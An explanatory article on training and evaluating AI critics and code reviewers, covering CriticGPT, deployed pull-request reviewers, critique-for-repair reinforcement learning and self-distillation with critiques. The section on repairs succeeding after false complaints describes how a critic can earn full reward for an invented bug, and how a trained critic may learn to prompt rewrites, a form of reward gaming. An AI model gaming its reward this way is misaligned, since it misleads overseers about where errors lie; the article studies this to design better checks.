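*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early OpenAI study, tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. The researchers trained the model on critiques that people had written. One critique pointed out that a story was set in a video game, not in a medieval kingdom as the summary said. Evaluators then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or after seeing eight of the model's critiques.

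Some summaries had a flaw that the writer had hidden on purpose. Evaluators found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers considered 71% of the evaluators' critiques valid when evaluators had the model's help and 73% when they did not. But evaluators with help submitted more critiques, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

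The critiques also lowered people's scores. Evaluators gave the model's own summaries an average of 5.6 out of 7 without critiques and 4.9 with them.

### Training a critic on inserted bugs

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes passages of code and comments on them. In one example, a function is supposed to open files only in a certain directory, and it checks this by comparing the start of the file path. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another directory would also pass the check if that directory's name began with the same characters.

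In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the code and were asked to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

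Contractors could tell a good critique from a bad one more easily when they knew where a bug was. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, perhaps because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases for naturally occurring bugs, and in over 80% for inserted bugs, which are more like its training data. The human reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues note that better reviewers surely exist.

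Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques, added a bonus to each one's reward-model score for every passage it quoted, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produced longer critiques. The researchers did not know which balance would help human evaluators most.

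Contractors working with CriticGPT did better on this trade-off than the model alone. When they started from its draft, they often deleted comments but seldom added any. Their critiques were about as complete as the model's and much more complete than those by people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than the model's, but more than critiques people wrote without help.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is uneven because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Part of the gain may therefore come from selecting suspicious answers, which could also be done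 with a score alone.

### Code reviewers in daily use

Newer reviewers comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of this reviewer's comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a rate of about 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which flags violations of written coding rules.

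These rates measure how developers respond, not whether the comments are right. An author may accept a needless change because it is easier than arguing, or leave a real bug for later. At OpenAI, the coding model Codex often helps write the change, which makes accepting a comment even easier.

Developers seem more likely to act on a comment when it is attached to the code it concerns. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, collected 22,326 comments by 16 review tools on GitHub. Comments on specific blocks of code were more likely to lead to changes, as were short comments and ones that included code. The most popular tool reviews a whole file and usually attaches its comment to the last changed block, so developers have to work out which lines the comment refers to. The study is observational, and that tool wrote 88% of the comments, so other differences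 between tools could explain part of the pattern.

False alarms waste reviewers' time and reduce their trust. One developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described being flooded with false alarms and missing real issues "because you start ignoring the feedback". In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 89% of those asked about AI comments said they check whether the comments are valid, which is necessary even when a comment is right.

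Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

$$P\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - (1-P)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

where *P* is the probability that the comment is correct, $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost it avoids if so, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of checking it and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the additional damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth showing if

$$P > \frac{C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false}}}$$

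Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste two hours is worth showing if it has more than a 12% chance of being right. For an issue that would waste only 10 minutes, the threshold is 75%. A reviewer should therefore be willing to speculate about severe bugs but mention small ones only when it is fairly sure.

The right balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms also depends on who uses the issues. Trębacz and colleagues accept oversensitive verifiers when training code-writing models, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more, but they tune the deployed reviewer to raise fewer false alarms. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) uses a second fine-tuned model to filter out wrong comments before developers see them.

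### What an explanation and a fix add

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short Python and Java programs. Farrag asked only whether a program was correct in one prompt, and also asked for an explanation and a fix in another.

| | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.7% | 5.9% |
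| Buggy programs accepted | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Fixes that pass the tests, after a correct rejection | – | 93.1% |

Suppose 10 of 100 submitted programs are buggy. At these rates, the longer prompt adds about two false alarms and provides 9.2 working fixes. About a third of the rejected programs would be correct, compared with a quarter under the short prompt. That is probably a good trade for a developer who has to repair the code anyway, but it is not for an automatic filter that only accepts or rejects programs.

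The rejections also exposed mistakes in the benchmark. Farrag examined the programs labeled correct that models had rejected under the longer prompt, and found inputs that revealed real defects in 79 of them. Under the benchmark's original labels and scoring, the models would have appeared to reject 20.3% of the correct programs with that prompt, instead of 5.9%. A claim about a specific bug can be tested by running the program, even when the claim contradicts the label.

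### Rewarding critiques that lead to repairs

If cited issues are meant to help fix the work, developers can reward a critic when the fix succeeds. *RL4F* (2023) trained a critic this way, with GPT-3 making the fixes.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming problems. In its method, CTRL, a critic model writes several critiques of a program. A second model, which does not change during training, revises the program once for each critique. A critique gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. GRPO trains the critic on these rewards, so no one has to mark any errors.

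Before this stage, the critic went through supervised fine-tuning. A model wrote the example critiques with access to test results, which the researchers then removed from the input. These are the results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, as shares of all solutions:

| Critic | Correct after revision | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88% | – | – |
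| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Same critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the average F1 of the critic's verdicts from 61.2 to 68.6 but left the success rate after revision unchanged. The revisions broke 38% of the programs that had worked (3.03 out of 7.88). Reinforcement learning raised F1 only slightly, to 69.1, but it reduced the share of working programs that revisions broke to 11% and made repairs more common. A critic can therefore become much more useful for repair without judging correctness much better. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains for both abilities in two stages.

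The CTRL critic also helped a stronger model than the one it trained with. One round of its critiques raised GPT-4o's success rate from 20.61% to 23.03%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it to 20.97%.

Issues written by people can also guide repairs. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues at Meta (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on 64,000 review comments paired with the resulting code changes. The model reproduced the developer's change exactly in 68% of cases, nine percentage points more than GPT-4o. After a safety trial, they showed the suggested fixes only to the code's author, and reviews took no longer than before.

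### Testing critiques by their corrections

Repairs can also test existing critics. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) first had people rate critiques from an older benchmark that checks only the verdict. They found that 81.3% of the critiques had the right verdict, but nearly a third of those were of low quality.

In RealCritic, a model instead critiques a solution and then writes a corrected one, and is scored only on whether the new answer is right. Half of the given solutions are correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 55.1%, but 58.6% when it solved the same problems from scratch, so it would have done better by ignoring the given solution. o1-mini scored 65.6%, compared with 59.3% from scratch. Both models are now old, but the same comparison is still useful for newer ones.

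### A repair can succeed after a false complaint

Suppose a critic invents a sign error at step 2 of the solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x and advises starting again. A capable model might then solve the equation correctly and find −2, 0 and 2, which would earn the critic the full reward for a false issue. The critic would also earn the reward by stating the three solutions without citing an issue.

A failed repair doesn't show that an issue was false. A critic might correctly object to the division by x, and a weak model might then add the solution 0 but still miss −2.

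Xie and colleagues' critic may have learned partly to prompt new attempts. In its fine-tuning data, the advice for programs that failed completely was to start from scratch. After reinforcement learning, the revisions it prompted were less similar to the original programs (0.313 on average, compared with 0.482 for self-critique). Rewriting a hopeless program is often sensible, but a successful rewrite is weak evidence that the critic found the original mistake. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to stop models from solving problems from scratch.

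A better test compares the revision with one made without a critique. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, critiques led to better summaries than direct revision only when the system chose the best of several critiques. That advantage may disappear if direct revision gets the same computation. Researchers could also supply a critique of a different solution, or allow changes only at the cited location. If the program works after a small change there, the issue was probably real.

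Incomplete tests are another problem, because a program can pass them and still be wrong. In Farrag's study, 93.1% of fixes passed overall, but 85.1% passed on the programs with the strongest tests. Those programs may also have been harder to fix, so the tests might not explain the whole difference.

### Training the model that made the error

A score gives a model little guidance about which part of its reasoning to change. GRPO assigns one advantage to an entire solution and provides no signal if every solution in a group is wrong. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof generator cites issues in its own proofs, but its reward still applies to the whole output.

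On-policy self-distillation is a way to give each token its own signal. A model, the student, writes a solution. The same model then acts as a teacher, reading the solution with additional information *b*, such as a correct solution. It writes nothing and only computes how likely each of the student's tokens is:

$$\Delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, b, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

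If $\Delta_t$ is negative, the extra information makes token $y_t$ less likely, and training can discourage that token. The method works as intended only if this happens mainly at the student's errors.

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) marked errors in wrong solutions and compared the teacher's reaction in the 20 tokens after the first error with its reaction after earlier sound sentences. They found that the teacher generally does not react more strongly to the error. They then had a model with access to the correct solution write a critique, and gave the teacher this critique instead. Each cited issue quotes the student's solution and explains why the quoted part is wrong.

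These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A useful teacher should have a positive value in the first column and a negative value in the second.

| What the teacher sees | Reaction at the error | Change in the probability of the student's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 | +0.11 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 |
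| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B | +0.16 | −0.07 |

According to the researchers, finding an error requires comparing the two solutions step by step, which a model can do while writing a critique but not while scoring tokens. The critics had the same correct solution as the teacher, so the difference does not come from extra information about the problem.

The quote accounts for most of the reaction at the right place, while the reason accounts for most of the shift away from the mistake. With a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, the value for this shift was −0.79 with the full critique but +0.21 with the quote alone, which would make the mistaken continuation more likely.

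Critics often missed the error even when given the correct solution. Across three sets of problems, GPT-5.2 quoted something within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of the wrong solutions, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18% to 21%. In one puzzle, the student model wrongly concluded that a character named Liam was a knave. When it critiqued its own solution, it quoted that conclusion as an error and then said the conclusion was correct.

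Maniparambil and colleagues also trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles with four to eight people, and tested it on puzzles with nine to eleven:

| Training method | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 56.4% |
| Self-distillation from correct solutions | 56.7% |
| Same, with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 60.6% |
| Same, with the student's own critiques | 59.3% |

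Adding critiques to GRPO helped about as much as using a teacher that only scores. That teacher's signal was therefore useful for training even though it didn't reliably locate errors. Combining critiques with that teacher gave the best result. But there were only 300 larger puzzles, so if the model answered each one once, the standard error of each figure would be nearly three points. The 3.9-point gain from adding critiques to self-distillation is therefore uncertain.

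There is even less evidence about the case where every solution in a group is wrong. A pilot used four puzzles that a related model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. GRPO alone solved one, and training with critiques solved two that GRPO did not. The pilot ran each method only once.

### What the issues cost, and when a score is enough

In these experiments, writing critiques took 6% of each training step when the student wrote its own, and about a fifth when GPT-5 mini did. These shares were low partly because only 16 to 18 of the 128 solutions per step received a critique. Human annotators take far longer. At 50 minutes per critique, they would need over 800 hours to write 1,000 like those in the CriticGPT study. Rewards based on tests avoid this annotation time, but only for work that a program can check.

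A score alone is enough when the only decision is which candidate to keep, as when Scout chooses among an agent's attempts. It is also enough for discarding bad training examples or for reinforcement learning on tasks where a model already succeeds some of the time. Nobody reads the issues in those cases, so writing them is worthwhile only if it improves the score's accuracy enough to justify the extra computation.

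A score can also reflect flaws that a model can't put into words. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at recognising poor answers than at explaining what was wrong with them, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. If a verifier gives a low score but finds no specific issue, forcing it to cite one may produce a false complaint.

Scores and cited issues can be combined to save money. Saunders and colleagues suggest using the model's estimate of whether an answer has a flaw to decide whether to ask for a critique. A verifier could then score every piece of work and cite issues only when someone will repair the work, check the verdict or train on the mistakes.
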